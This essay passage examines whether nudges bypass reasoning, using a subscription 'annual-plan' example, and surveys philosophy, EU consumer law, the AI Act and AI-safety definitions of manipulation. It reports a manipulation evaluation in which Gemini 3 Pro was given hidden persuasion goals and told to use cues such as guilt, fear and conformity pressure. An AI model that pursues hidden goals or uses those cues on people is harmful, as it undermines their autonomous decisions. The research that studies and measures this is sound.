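Levy's argument is weakest when nobody is recommending anything. Candidates at the top of a ballot gain a small advantage, even though officials list them alphabetically or draw the order by lot. Levy says a reasoning mechanism is misfiring here. Parmer, who is sympathetic to Levy's view, objects that we can't assess this without knowing how the mechanism works and what would count as a misfire. Otherwise a defender could explain away any failure, and no evidence could show that a nudge had bypassed reason.

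In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy (2017) counts a process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. He expects evolved mechanisms for handling information to qualify, since natural selection tends to remove those that make us reason badly. But he admits that a mechanism may help only in the domain it evolved for, which is often hard to identify. For example, copying neighbours may have helped people find food but may not help them choose a subscription.

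In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas questions whether people recognise these recommendations. He imagines someone who treats every receipt she finds on the ground as a tip to visit the shop that issued it. Occasionally someone has dropped a receipt as a tip, but she would have visited the shop even if it had been dropped by accident. Similarly, shoppers may respond to food at eye level regardless of why it was put there. Douglas cites a field experiment by Floor Kroese and colleagues in which a food-placement nudge worked equally well whether or not the experimenters disclosed their motives.

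This evidence isn't decisive, because hearing that the shop was recommending the food would add nothing if shoppers already assumed it. Telling them that the staff had arranged the shelves at random would be more informative. Similarly, the subscription company could tell half its users that it sends the annual-plan message to everyone. If the share choosing the plan still rose to 73% in that group, those users probably weren't treating the message as evidence about themselves.

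### What the wording gives away

The surgeon in the first section could cite either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and most models count it as a bias if the wording sways the patient. Craig McKenzie and other psychologists argue that the two statements can carry different information, since speakers don't choose their words at random. In their experiments, people were more likely to mention a treatment's death rate when other treatments had lower ones, and more likely to use favourable wording for things they liked.

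Suppose half of all operations are better than the usual alternative, and surgeons quote the survival rate for 80% of the better operations and 40% of the worse ones, and the death rate for the rest. By Bayes' rule, a patient who hears the survival rate should be 67% confident that the operation is one of the better ones. If she hears the death rate, she should be only 25% confident. If an experimenter picks the wording by tossing a coin, the wording is not evidence about the operation, but the patient doesn't know that.

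The psychologists tested whether such inferences are strong enough to explain the effect of wording. Some participants read about a basketball player's "shots made" and others about his "shots missed", and both groups estimated how well players do on average. Those who read about shots made guessed a lower average, which made this player look better by comparison. The psychologists then gave these estimates to new participants, who all read the same neutral description of the player. The new participants rated him higher if their estimate came from someone who had read about shots made, so the inferences alone reproduced the usual effect.

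This shows that people could be responding reasonably to the wording, but it doesn't show that everyone who responds to it is. The psychologists themselves accept that some effects of context may have no rational explanation. The patient's inference also depends on her surgeon talking as other surgeons do, and a surgeon who knows about the effect can choose the wording to mislead her. With the annual-plan message, the user can infer from the wording which plan the company wants to sell, but that may tell her very little about which plan suits her.

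### Rationality that depends on the surroundings

Douglas sets out the ecological account of rationality that the philosopher Andreas Schmidt uses to defend nudges. On this account, a way of deciding is rational to the extent that it reliably helps a person with her particular psychology achieve her ends in her type of environment. Many heuristics do this, so a nudge that uses them needn't rely on irrationality. A nudge can even make people more rational. If people who want to be healthy tend to pick the food they notice first, a cafeteria that puts the healthiest food at eye level makes their habit a better way to achieve that end.

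"Type of environment" is ambiguous. Douglas asks whether someone choosing food in a prison cafeteria is in an environment for choosing between items, between foods, or between foods in a prison cafeteria. The same problem arises for the subscription user. Suppose copying similar people leads to the better option 80% of the time in everyday life and 60% of the time with subscriptions, but only 45% of the time when a seller decides what to reveal about the crowd. All three descriptions fit her situation, and how rational she is depends on which one we use.

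Under Schmidt's standard, a company can also make her less rational without changing how she thinks. If the company starts sending its message to people the annual plan doesn't suit, following the crowd becomes a less reliable rule. A software fault that sent the message to the wrong people would make her less rational in the same way, so the standard doesn't help a definition of manipulation put the blame on the company.

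Douglas argues that Schmidt's and Levy's defences also excuse things most people would find objectionable. In his main example, a prison cafeteria is so cool that prisoners drink too little. To protect the prisoners' health, the staff spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air. The prisoners know about it but have nowhere else to eat.

The spray seems acceptable by Schmidt's standard. Thirst usually leads people to drink when they need water, so the spray doesn't rely on an irrational process. It also makes the prisoners' thirst a better guide to what they need, which should make them more rational.

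Levy could object that spraying the hormone doesn't give the prisoners a reason to drink. But Douglas thinks the most plausible version of Levy's view is that an influence gives someone a reason if it expresses that she has one and her response depends on whether she really does. The spray meets the first condition because the staff use it in the belief that the prisoners have reason to drink. It meets the second if the hormone works better on prisoners who are more dehydrated, because their response then depends on how much reason they have to drink. If it meets both, the spray gives reasons in the same sense as a nudge.

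I expect the most resistance to the claim that spraying a hormone expresses anything. Acting on a belief isn't the same as communicating it. A landlord who turns off the heating because he thinks his tenant should leave hasn't told her why she should. But the same objection applies to placing food at eye level, so anyone who defends that nudge needs to explain how it differs from the spray. Douglas allows that there may be a difference, and that defenders could also accept that such a spray can treat people as rational. The annual-plan message is easier to tell apart from the spray because it makes a claim that users can question, which is harder to say of a box that the company has already ticked.

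### Using a rule without being stuck with it

Parmer sets two conditions for reasoning well with a heuristic that a nudge has triggered. The heuristic must be a good rule for the situation, and the person must be able to set it aside when she sees a better way to decide.

A rule is good for someone only if she can follow it, and people seldom have the time or memory to weigh every consideration. Simple rules can also be surprisingly accurate. One scores each feature of an option as plus or minus one and adds up the scores. Parmer cites work showing that this rule can predict an option's quality better than multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates a separate weight for each feature, particularly when there are many features and they tend to go together.

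The second condition allows a person to respond to a nudge without giving in to it. Suppose she usually takes the first snack that seems good enough. She might look further because she expects to find something much better, or because she suspects that the shop arranged the shelves for its own benefit. Parmer's defence depends on whether such thoughts stop people from following the heuristic, but he knew of no direct test of this. The subscription company could run one by telling some users that it earns more from annual plans. If those users could not set the heuristic aside, the information would not change their choices.

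### When thinking has a cost

Resource rationality is a more exact version of the idea that a good rule must be usable. A resource-rational person uses the best procedure for a mind with limited time and computing power. The best procedure is the one whose choices have the highest value after subtracting a penalty for the time and computing power it uses.

Suppose the crowd's choice is wrong for the user 40% of the time, and choosing the wrong plan leaves her 5 units worse off. Following the crowd then loses her 2 units on average, so a full comparison that always found the right plan would be worth 2 units to her. As with the ten-minute comparison in the section on experiments, following the crowd is a mistake if comparing the plans takes no effort, but optimal if the effort is as bad for her as losing 3 units.

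The verdict can change again if we give her another option, such as a quick look at how often she has used the service.

| Procedure | Cost of thinking | Chance of the wrong plan | Average loss from wrong plans | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the crowd | 0 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Compare the plans fully | 3 | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Take a quick look at past use | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 | 1 |

Following the crowd is again a mistake, because taking a quick look is better. A modeller therefore has to decide which procedures the person could have used, as well as how much effort each one took.

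The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths, who helped develop resource rationality, use it to explain anchoring. On their account, people start from a number they have just considered and adjust it in steps. Each step takes effort, and later steps improve the estimate less than earlier ones.

A user estimating how many months she will want the service might start from the annual plan's 12, though unlimited thought would take her to 4. If each step of thought halves the remaining error, her estimate goes from 12 to 8, then 6, then 5. Suppose each month of error costs her $1 and each step takes $1.50 worth of effort. The first step saves $4 and the second saves $2, but the third would save only $1, so she should stop at 6, even though that is still too high. If she were in a hurry and each step took $3 worth of effort, she should stop at 8, so the model predicts more anchoring under time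 pressure.

A person making an estimate can't calculate how long to think each time, because she doesn't know the right answer and the calculation would itself take thought. Resource rationality is therefore more plausible as a standard for habits than for individual estimates. A habit of stopping after two steps can be optimal if it works well across the estimates she usually makes, even if it works badly this time.

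### Can any mistake be made rational?

A modeller who can freely set the penalty for thinking can make almost any behaviour count as rational. Suppose a user follows the crowd when the wrong plan would lose her 5. The modeller can explain this by setting the penalty for comparing the plans to at least 2. If she still follows the crowd when the wrong plan would lose her 500, the modeller can raise the penalty to 200. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, under which a person counts as perfectly rational because she is assumed to want whatever she does.

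To avoid this, researchers have to estimate the cost from something other than the choice they want to explain. They could time the comparison and find out how much people charge for equally dull work. Suppose this gives a cost of 3 and the crowd is wrong 40% of the time. If the user's only alternative is a full comparison, she should follow the crowd when the wrong plan would cost her less than 7.5 and compare the plans when it would cost more. If people still follow the crowd when the wrong plan would cost them 50, either they are making a mistake or the model is wrong.

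A modeller could still reply that noticing how much is at stake takes effort too. Researchers can test that separately, for example by putting the amount in large type, but they can't rule out every further explanation of this kind. They also have to decide which burdens count. A user who hates arithmetic might pay $50 to avoid ten minutes of it. One modeller could treat this dislike as a real burden of comparing the plans and another as an irrational aversion that the company exploits, and the amount the user would pay doesn't determine which of them is right.

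### Exploiting a good rule

A rule can be optimal and still leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose the company sends its message to 100 people, and the annual plan is wrong for 40 of them. As before, choosing the wrong plan costs 5 and a full comparison costs 3, and there is no quicker way to check. The company then broadens its definition of "customers like you" so that it can truthfully send the message to 15 more people, all of whom would be better off paying monthly.

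The plan is now wrong for 55 of the 115 recipients, or 48%. Following the crowd costs each recipient 2.4 on average, which is still less than the cost of comparing the plans (3) or doing the opposite of the crowd (2.6). So even a user who knew exactly what the company had done should follow the crowd. The company makes 15 more sales, and each of those 15 buyers loses 5.

If users don't know about the change, the company can also send the message to 100 extra people the plan doesn't suit, making it wrong for 140 of 200 recipients. Following the crowd would then cost 3.5 on average, and users would do better to ignore the message and pay monthly. But a user with good reason to think the crowd is wrong only 40% of the time is still using the best procedure she can by following it. If manipulation has to work through irrationality, the company hasn't manipulated anyone in either case.

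In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) makes a similar point with a political example. A candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. They conclude that he shares their values, which gives them an apparent reason to vote for him. His plan depends on their drawing that inference, so he hasn't bypassed their rational capacities.

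One could answer that he subverted those capacities by giving them misleading input. Kenton and colleagues' definition would also cover the case, since it includes influence through a faulty mental state. But Gorin thinks even good reasons can be used to manipulate. He imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, the liar spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. Gorin says the liar was manipulating you all along, though everything you were told was true and you had good reason to trust him.

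This relies on an intuition that not everyone will share. Someone could say he was only preparing to manipulate you and never got the chance. The candidate's case is more convincing because the voters do act on a false impression.

Another of Gorin's cases can be read differently if wording carries information. A doctor doesn't want to give a scarce treatment to a 90-year-old patient who is determined to try everything. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. Gorin thinks it plausible that she behaved irrationally, given what she values. But she may have inferred from the gloomy wording that her doctor was against the treatment, and she would have been right. She couldn't tell from the wording that he was partly thinking of other patients who might benefit more, so he may have manipulated her even if she reasoned well.

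Parmer reaches a similar conclusion about a grocer who puts high-profit, lower-quality snacks by the entrance. Customers who take the first satisfactory snack may be reasoning well and could always look further. Many see no reason to, even though there are better snacks at about the same price near the tills. Parmer thinks the grocer manipulates them by relying on their ability to guide themselves, and that this undermines their autonomy in some other way. He doesn't say exactly how, so the case does more to show what is wrong with the bypassing criterion than to replace it.

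### Nudges and boosts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) use the term "boosts" for measures that foster people's competence to make their own choices instead of steering people. A boost for subscription users might teach them to divide the annual price by the monthly price. With an $80 annual plan and a $10 monthly fee, they would learn that the annual plan saves money only if they want the service for more than eight months. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff list seven differences between boosts and nudges, including how they affect behaviour and how easily their effects can be reversed.

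In *Nudge Versus Boost*, Sims and Müller (2018) argue that knowing a policy is a boost is not enough to tell that it is permissible. They argue that any way of distinguishing boosts from nudges that would support this inference is circular, whether it starts from typical examples or from causal mechanisms.

The subscription example shows how the circularity can arise. If we define a boost as something that works through a person's reasoning, we first have to know whether following the crowd is reasoning, which is the point in dispute. We could avoid that question by defining a boost by how long its effects last, which we can measure. But lasting effects don't make an intervention respectful of people's reason. An advertising campaign, for example, could give people a lasting habit of trusting the crowd.

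Grüne-Yanoff (2018) defends the distinction differently, saying that a nudge works whether or not the person understands it, approves of it or takes part, so the two kinds of policy need different justifications. One can partly test this difference. A ticked box can work on people who never notice it, but a lesson in dividing prices won't help users who ignore it or don't understand it. The test distinguishes less clearly between a lesson and the annual-plan message, which users also have to read and understand.

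Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) say in *A reply to Luc Bovens* that nudges accept human limitations and make use of them, while boosts try to develop human potential. This distinction still requires deciding which habits are limitations. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, counts his own work teaching people to use better decision tools as nudging in a broad sense. But he objects to justifying nudges by people's supposed irrationality, because this blames individual minds and overlooks the institutions that take advantage of people.

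*Nudge versus boost* (2020), a separate paper with a similar title, models a boost as permanently removing the bias that makes a nudge possible, at no cost to the policymaker. This definition is precise, but it assumes we already know what the bias is. Suppose a course trained every user to compare the plans fully instead of following the crowd. Each user would save 2 on average if the comparison were free, but would be 1 worse off if it cost 3 and nothing quicker were available, because the course would have removed a rule that served her well.

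## Manipulation tests for language models and the average consumer in EU law

Developers who test chatbots for manipulation and courts that rule on sales practices can't wait for philosophers to agree on whether following the crowd is reasoning. Both have found ways to decide cases without a mathematical model of the person. Google DeepMind checks what its models write against a list of manipulative techniques, and courts applying European consumer law consider how a hypothetical "average consumer" would respond.

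### A map of manipulative techniques

Google DeepMind's list goes back to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion changes or reinforces what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An AI's output is manipulative if it is likely to influence people in two ways at once:

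- by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, or by misrepresenting information;
- in a way likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

The second condition allows for messages that use a heuristic harmlessly. Nobody can check this condition just by reading the message, so in practice the test relies mostly on a map of techniques, which El-Sayed and colleagues drew up from published research and workshops with academics. The map has six groups: trust and rapport, human-like features, personalisation, deception, changes to how choices appear, and "manipulative strategies". The last group includes fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating, threats and social conformity pressure. They say the main purpose of these strategies is to bypass rational decision-making, so they in effect assume that anything in the group meets the second condition.

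El-Sayed and colleagues' examples of social conformity pressure include statements about what most other people do in a given situation. The annual-plan message is such a statement, which would make it manipulative, but it is arguably also a relevant fact, which would make it rational persuasion. They admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. The coach's evidence can at least be separated from the shaming, whereas the assistant's single sentence would be both the evidence and the pressure.

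### Eight cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tests for a shorter list of eight cues, which the researchers chose after consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The table's last column shows whether a true or justified statement could still fit the written definition.

| Cue | What counts | Could a true or justified statement count? |
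|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | No |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | No |
| Othering and maligning | Attributing bad traits to another group, or blaming someone unfairly | Sometimes |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel they have acted wrongly | Yes |
| Doubt in one's environment | Raising questions about what other people or institutions say | Yes |
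| Doubt in one's perception | Questioning someone's perspective, abilities or memory | Yes |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow a group's norms | Yes |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing someone to decide by stressing limited time or supply | Yes |

An accurate warning about a dangerous drug is therefore not an appeal to fear. But a truthful reminder that a discount ends tonight could still count as false urgency, and a chatbot that correctly points out an error in a newspaper could count as creating doubt in someone's environment.

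None of the definitions depends on how the listener responds. If a user hears about the deadline, checks it and calmly decides she has enough time, the chatbot has still used the cue. The list defines these ways of talking as threats to people's ability to deliberate, and the test checks whether the chatbot uses them.

The annual-plan message probably passes this version of the test because it reports what other customers do without pressing anyone to do the same. If the assistant added "you don't want to be the only one still paying monthly", that would be social conformity pressure. The 2024 map includes the original message but the 2026 definition probably leaves it out, even though two researchers worked on both.

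A second language model, called the judge, classifies each of the chatbot's replies as containing a cue or not. It was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples that academic experts had labelled. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57% of the time.

They then asked experts to label a few of the hard cases, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and slightly below zero between the experts and laypeople. The researchers think the judge has captured a more stable version of the cues than laypeople have. A score of 0.15 is weak support for that, and it suggests that labels in borderline cases depend heavily on who applies the written definitions.

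### Ten thousand conversations

The evaluation involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Most discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for high-speed rail. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative cues. In another they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A third group of participants read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to a model.

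The table shows how many of the people who started out on the opposite side ended up agreeing with the cards or the model.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers also asked people to act on their views. In the policy conversations, for example, 34% of those who read cards were willing to sign a petition for the side the cards favoured, compared with 39% of those who talked to the model when it had only a goal and 40% of those who talked to it when it was trying to manipulate them.

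The judge counted cues only in the policy conversations because the researchers had checked its accuracy only on that topic. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Although the model used the listed techniques more than three times as often when told to manipulate, there was no significant difference in how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

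Instructions to manipulate did raise the share of people who changed sides in the health conversations, from 41% to 55%. The researchers did not count the cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused the increase. Another possible explanation is that the model without those instructions was dull. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable on health, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to its script.

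People were less likely to come round to the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. The model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. An experiment that told the model to use one of these cues in a random half of conversations could test whether the cue itself affects people's views.

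### What the list can stand in for

A list of manipulative techniques can be useful even if it doesn't predict influence. Someone who tries to gaslight you and fails has still wronged you, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats the use of manipulative cues as a harm separate from any change of mind. The results are more of a problem if the list is meant to show that the model bypassed people's reasoning, because the evaluation measures only how often the model uses certain techniques and how often people change their minds. A participant who was persuaded by a sound argument about construction costs counts the same as one who gave in to a guilt trip.

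The list also omits things that the evaluation's own definitions seem to cover. Under those definitions, rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. When the model had only a hidden goal, 91% of its replies in the policy conversations contained no cue, even though its goal was concealed in all of them. The 2024 map also includes cherry-picking, which means sharing information selectively, but the eight cues don't. Everyone in the experiment received one-sided information, including the people who only read cards, so by the 2024 map even the comparison group may have encountered some manipulation.

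A reply judged against a fixed list gets the same label in every country, but people's responses varied a lot between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to act on their views about policy and health, even though the conversations strengthened their existing beliefs less often. If manipulation depends on what happens in the listener's mind, a list of what the speaker says cannot fully capture it.

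### The average consumer

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that it bans in all circumstances. One is telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger unless she buys, which is a guilt appeal. The ban applies whether or not she is persuaded, and whether or not the trader's job really is in danger.

The directive applies a general test to any practice not on the list. The practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. A practice materially distorts her behaviour if it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision, and so causes her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made.

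The EU test resembles the formal definitions of manipulation in the first section, but its baseline is easier to measure than most of theirs because it is what the average consumer would have done without the practice, rather than what a perfect reasoner would have done. For the annual-plan message, the difficult part is determining whether it impaired or improved users' ability to make an informed decision.

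Courts consider a consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. Under the directive, this is not a statistical test, and national courts must use their own judgement to decide how such a person would typically react. If a practice targets a particular group, they consider an average member of that group instead.

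### Can the average consumer be biased?

An Italian court put this question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Compass Banca SpA v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024). The case concerned a bank that offered personal loans and insurance together. The insurance often covered risks unconnected with the loan. Customers could take the loan without it, but Italy's competition authority thought the bank's presentation made the two look inseparable. The authority wanted the bank to wait seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused, but offered to contact customers after seven days to confirm that they still wanted the insurance, and to pay the premium for those days itself. The authority rejected this offer and fined the bank €4.7 million.

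The bank appealed, and the Italian court asked whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect research on bounded rationality as well as *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory. According to this research, people often decide without the information they need and make choices that a careful and well-informed person would not. The CJEU rephrased the question as whether the definition must also take into account that constraints such as cognitive biases can affect people's ability to make decisions.

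The court kept the existing definition but held that it doesn't rule out such biases. The average consumer is an objective standard, independent of what any particular customer knows. But courts shouldn't assess her reaction purely in theory and should take more realistic considerations into account. A person can be reasonably careful without being perfectly careful. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, point out that the court had accepted in earlier cases that consumers pay more attention to some products than to others, and that undue emphasis on part of the information can mislead them.

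A practice that risks triggering a bias is unfair only if somebody "duly" establishes that, in the particular circumstances, it affects a reasonably careful person strongly enough to materially distort her behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold.

The court also considered whether presenting the two offers together was an aggressive practice, which the directive defines as one involving harassment, coercion or undue influence. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the judgment, explains that the court thought it generally was not, because undue influence requires pressure. Framing an offer doesn't in itself pressure anyone, even if it creates a bias. But the practice could still be misleading if it gave people the impression that they couldn't have the loan without the insurance. If the Italian courts find it unfair, the authority can require a cooling-off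 period, unless something less intrusive would work equally well.

### The annual-plan message in court

The annual-plan message puts no obvious pressure on users, so a court would probably ask whether it is misleading. It could be, even though it is true, because the directive covers accurate information that misleads through its overall presentation. Much would depend on what "customers like you" means. If it means people who use the service about as much as you do, the message is useful evidence, but if it means people who live in the same country, users learn almost nothing about themselves from it, though they may reasonably think otherwise.

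The directive also covers leaving out information the average consumer needs. The company has a fair defence if users saw the price and the length of the contract before paying, but a weaker one if those details were in small print.

Suppose the definition of "like you" is sound and the price is clear, but most users follow the crowd without checking the price. The company could argue that a reasonably careful person would have checked. Its critics could reply that, after *Compass Banca*, a reasonably careful person may well follow the crowd, and that the assistant took advantage of this. The 73% figure doesn't settle this, because the average consumer test isn't statistical. A court could hold that the average consumer would have checked the price even if hardly any real consumers did.

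In *Towards the “real” consumer*, Davola (2025) says that behavioural research rarely finds anyone who matches the law's description of the average consumer. That description is at least partly a standard of how much care the law expects people to take, and most people can fall short of a standard. The finding is therefore less damaging than it would be if the description were only a prediction of behaviour. But the further the standard is from how real customers behave, the fewer of them the law protects.

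### The AI Act's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, uses wording very close to the directive's. It prohibits selling or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision";
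- this causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- the result is significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, published the same month, say "appreciably" means that the impairment must be substantial. They describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases or other vulnerabilities, and they exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. To stay within lawful persuasion, an AI system should give people accurate information, be open about its aims and leave them able to evaluate what it tells them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give a final interpretation of the Act.

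The annual-plan message would almost certainly fall outside this ban, however it influences users, because losing $30 on a subscription isn't significant harm. The consumer directive doesn't require significant harm, so the message could be an unfair commercial practice and still be lawful under the AI Act. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* deliberately covers smaller harms than the Act does, partly because small losses to many people may add up to a large loss for society.

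### Standards that people can argue with

Anyone can read the definition of an appeal to guilt and object that it is too broad, and the researchers can rewrite it. Compass Banca could contest the authority's view of its customers in court, where an insurer, the Italian government and the European Commission also submitted arguments. In *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, Poznański partly approves of the judgment and partly criticises it, but thinks it allows courts to change how they construct the average consumer. Legislators can also change the standard, and Hinrichs and De Hert mention a possible Digital Fairness Act that would protect people against specific vulnerabilities online.

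By contrast, someone whose feedback helps train a chatbot by ordinary RLHF has nobody to complain to if the training program sets β at 1 and treats her habit of following the crowd as a preference. She will probably never find out that it did. Developers could publish such assumptions and explain why they chose them, and people could then dispute them as they dispute judgments.

A standard that people can argue with still needs an account of ordinary reasoning, and in EU law that account has to come from the word "reasonably". *Who is the average consumer?* argues that national judges are deciding how much protection consumers should have, which behavioural research can inform but can't settle. Hinrichs and De Hert expect courts in different countries to diverge. One court could hold that a reasonable person would treat "most customers like you" as a tip worth following, and another that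 she would ask about the price first, even if both accepted the same evidence about what the company's users did.

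## Definitions that try to do without the dividing line

A court can rely on the word "reasonably" without defining it, but someone designing an AI system has to spell out what it means. Some AI safety researchers have therefore looked for definitions of manipulation that don't sort a person's mental steps into reasoning and bias, and that depend instead on, for example, what the AI was aiming for or what the person would have wanted without the AI's influence. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes reviews these proposals and concludes that none of them does what he needs. He wants a concept he could build into the motivation of a future AI that would still constrain it once it understood people far better than they understand themselves. A definition that fails this test could still be useful to a regulator.

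Byrnes thinks people ordinarily detect manipulation by tracing an action back to somebody's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the action to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as his instrument. But this assumes free will has no causes, whereas every desire has causes, including things other people have said. Tracing a user's purchase back through the annual-plan message doesn't tell us where to stop. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

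One commenter replied that deception, at least, can be defined without free will. A deceives H if A says something that predictably gives H a false belief, and H acts on that belief in a way that suits A. This definition covers Bob's lie, but to apply it to a true sentence like the annual-plan message, we need to know what a user ought to believe after reading it.

### What she would have wanted anyway

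Byrnes starts with a stopgap that Max Harms proposed in 2024. It compares what a person values after the AI acts with what she would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and penalises any difference. Harms's formula for how good an AI's policy is can be written as

score = empowerment × similarity between her values with the AI's policy and without it

Similarity runs from 1, when the two distributions of possible values are identical, to 0, when they don't overlap. Harms admits that the formula discourages good advice as well as manipulation.

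Suppose we treat preferring a plan as a value, and measure similarity by overlap. Without the message, 27% of users prefer the annual plan and 73% the monthly one. With it, the shares reverse. The two distributions overlap by 27 + 27 = 54%, so if empowerment stays the same, the message cuts the assistant's score nearly in half. The penalty would be just as large if the assistant had won over the same users by truthfully announcing a price cut. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what a person wants.

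Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. In his view, an AI may change someone's plans by telling them that a shop is closed, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them harrowing stories about the animals. Byrnes then conceded that his objection might be overstated, though he still didn't know how to build the distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

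Under this narrower version, the annual-plan message is fine if it only helps users judge which plan will save them money, but not if it makes them care more about fitting in. If they follow the crowd automatically, their values don't change, so similarity stays at 1. Harms's formula can still capture this problem through empowerment, which measures how much the outcome depends on what the person values.

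For example, suppose a user values either the annual plan or the monthly plan at 1 and the other at 0, with equal probability. If she picks the plan she values, she gets 1, whereas a choice based on randomly drawn values would get her 0.5 on average. Her power is the difference, 0.5. If the message makes her pick the annual plan regardless of her values, she gets 0.5 on average with either her own values or randomly drawn ones, so her power is zero.

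But this calculation requires knowing her planner, meaning what she would choose under each possible set of values, and her behaviour can't reveal that. So the formula removes the need to judge her reasoning only by assuming a complete model of her.

The baseline also causes trouble when someone else tries to influence her. If a rival's advertising would have changed her values, an assistant that protects her from it moves her away from the baseline and loses points. Harms accepts this criticism and suggests comparing her values only over a brief moment, which would reduce the problem.

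### What she would conclude with unlimited time

Another possible baseline is what the person would eventually conclude on her own, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. On this view, an AI manipulates her if it pushes her away from that conclusion and counsels her if it pushes her towards it. Byrnes considers this worth exploring, although he doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for this.

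For users who care only about money, the right conclusion is to buy the annual plan if they will keep the service for more than eight months. Suppose the message changes the choices of 46 users, of whom 30 will keep the service for a year and 16 for five months. By this definition, the assistant has counselled 30 people and manipulated 16 with the same message. But falsely telling the 30 that the monthly plan was sold out would also have pushed them towards the right conclusion, and most people would call that manipulation.

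Whoever uses this definition must also specify the ideal conditions for reflection. Byrnes asks whether a person with infinite time would go mad, whether her reflection would have a definite result, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. Whoever sets the conditions must also decide whether a desire to do what others do is a bias to remove before she reflects or a preference to keep, which is the decision the definition was meant to avoid.

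A commenter on the review describes a proposal from the Alignment Research Center in which an AI consults many possible future versions of a person instead of one ideal self. The AI considers who the person would become after each action it could take now, and acts only if those future selves approve on the whole. This rules out an advert so persuasive that anyone who sees it comes to love paperclips, because the selves who never saw it would be appalled. With the annual-plan message, the selves who saw it might approve and the others might not, so the outcome would depend on how much weight each group gets.

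Another commenter suggests a test that the user could apply herself, based on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. Roughly, if she learned that she would be 64% confident tomorrow that the annual plan suits her, she should be 64% confident today. People readily defer to their future opinions when they expect to learn something, but not when they expect to be drunk. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more of it afterwards. The commenter calls a change of mind legitimate if it passes this test.

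The company could ask users in advance whether they would trust a choice they made after hearing what similar customers do. If they said yes, that would be decent evidence that the message isn't manipulative by their own standards. But those standards are an account of good reasoning, supplied by the user instead of the modeller. The commenter expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values.

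### When the AI changes the person judging it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what an AI should aim for if its actions can change what people want. They describe a person at each moment by a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model therefore doesn't have to sort these from one another. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. When the AI takes action a in situation s, both the situation and the cognitive state can change, with probability

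T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a)

An AI influences someone if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. Whether the influence is acceptable depends on the reward functions used to judge it.

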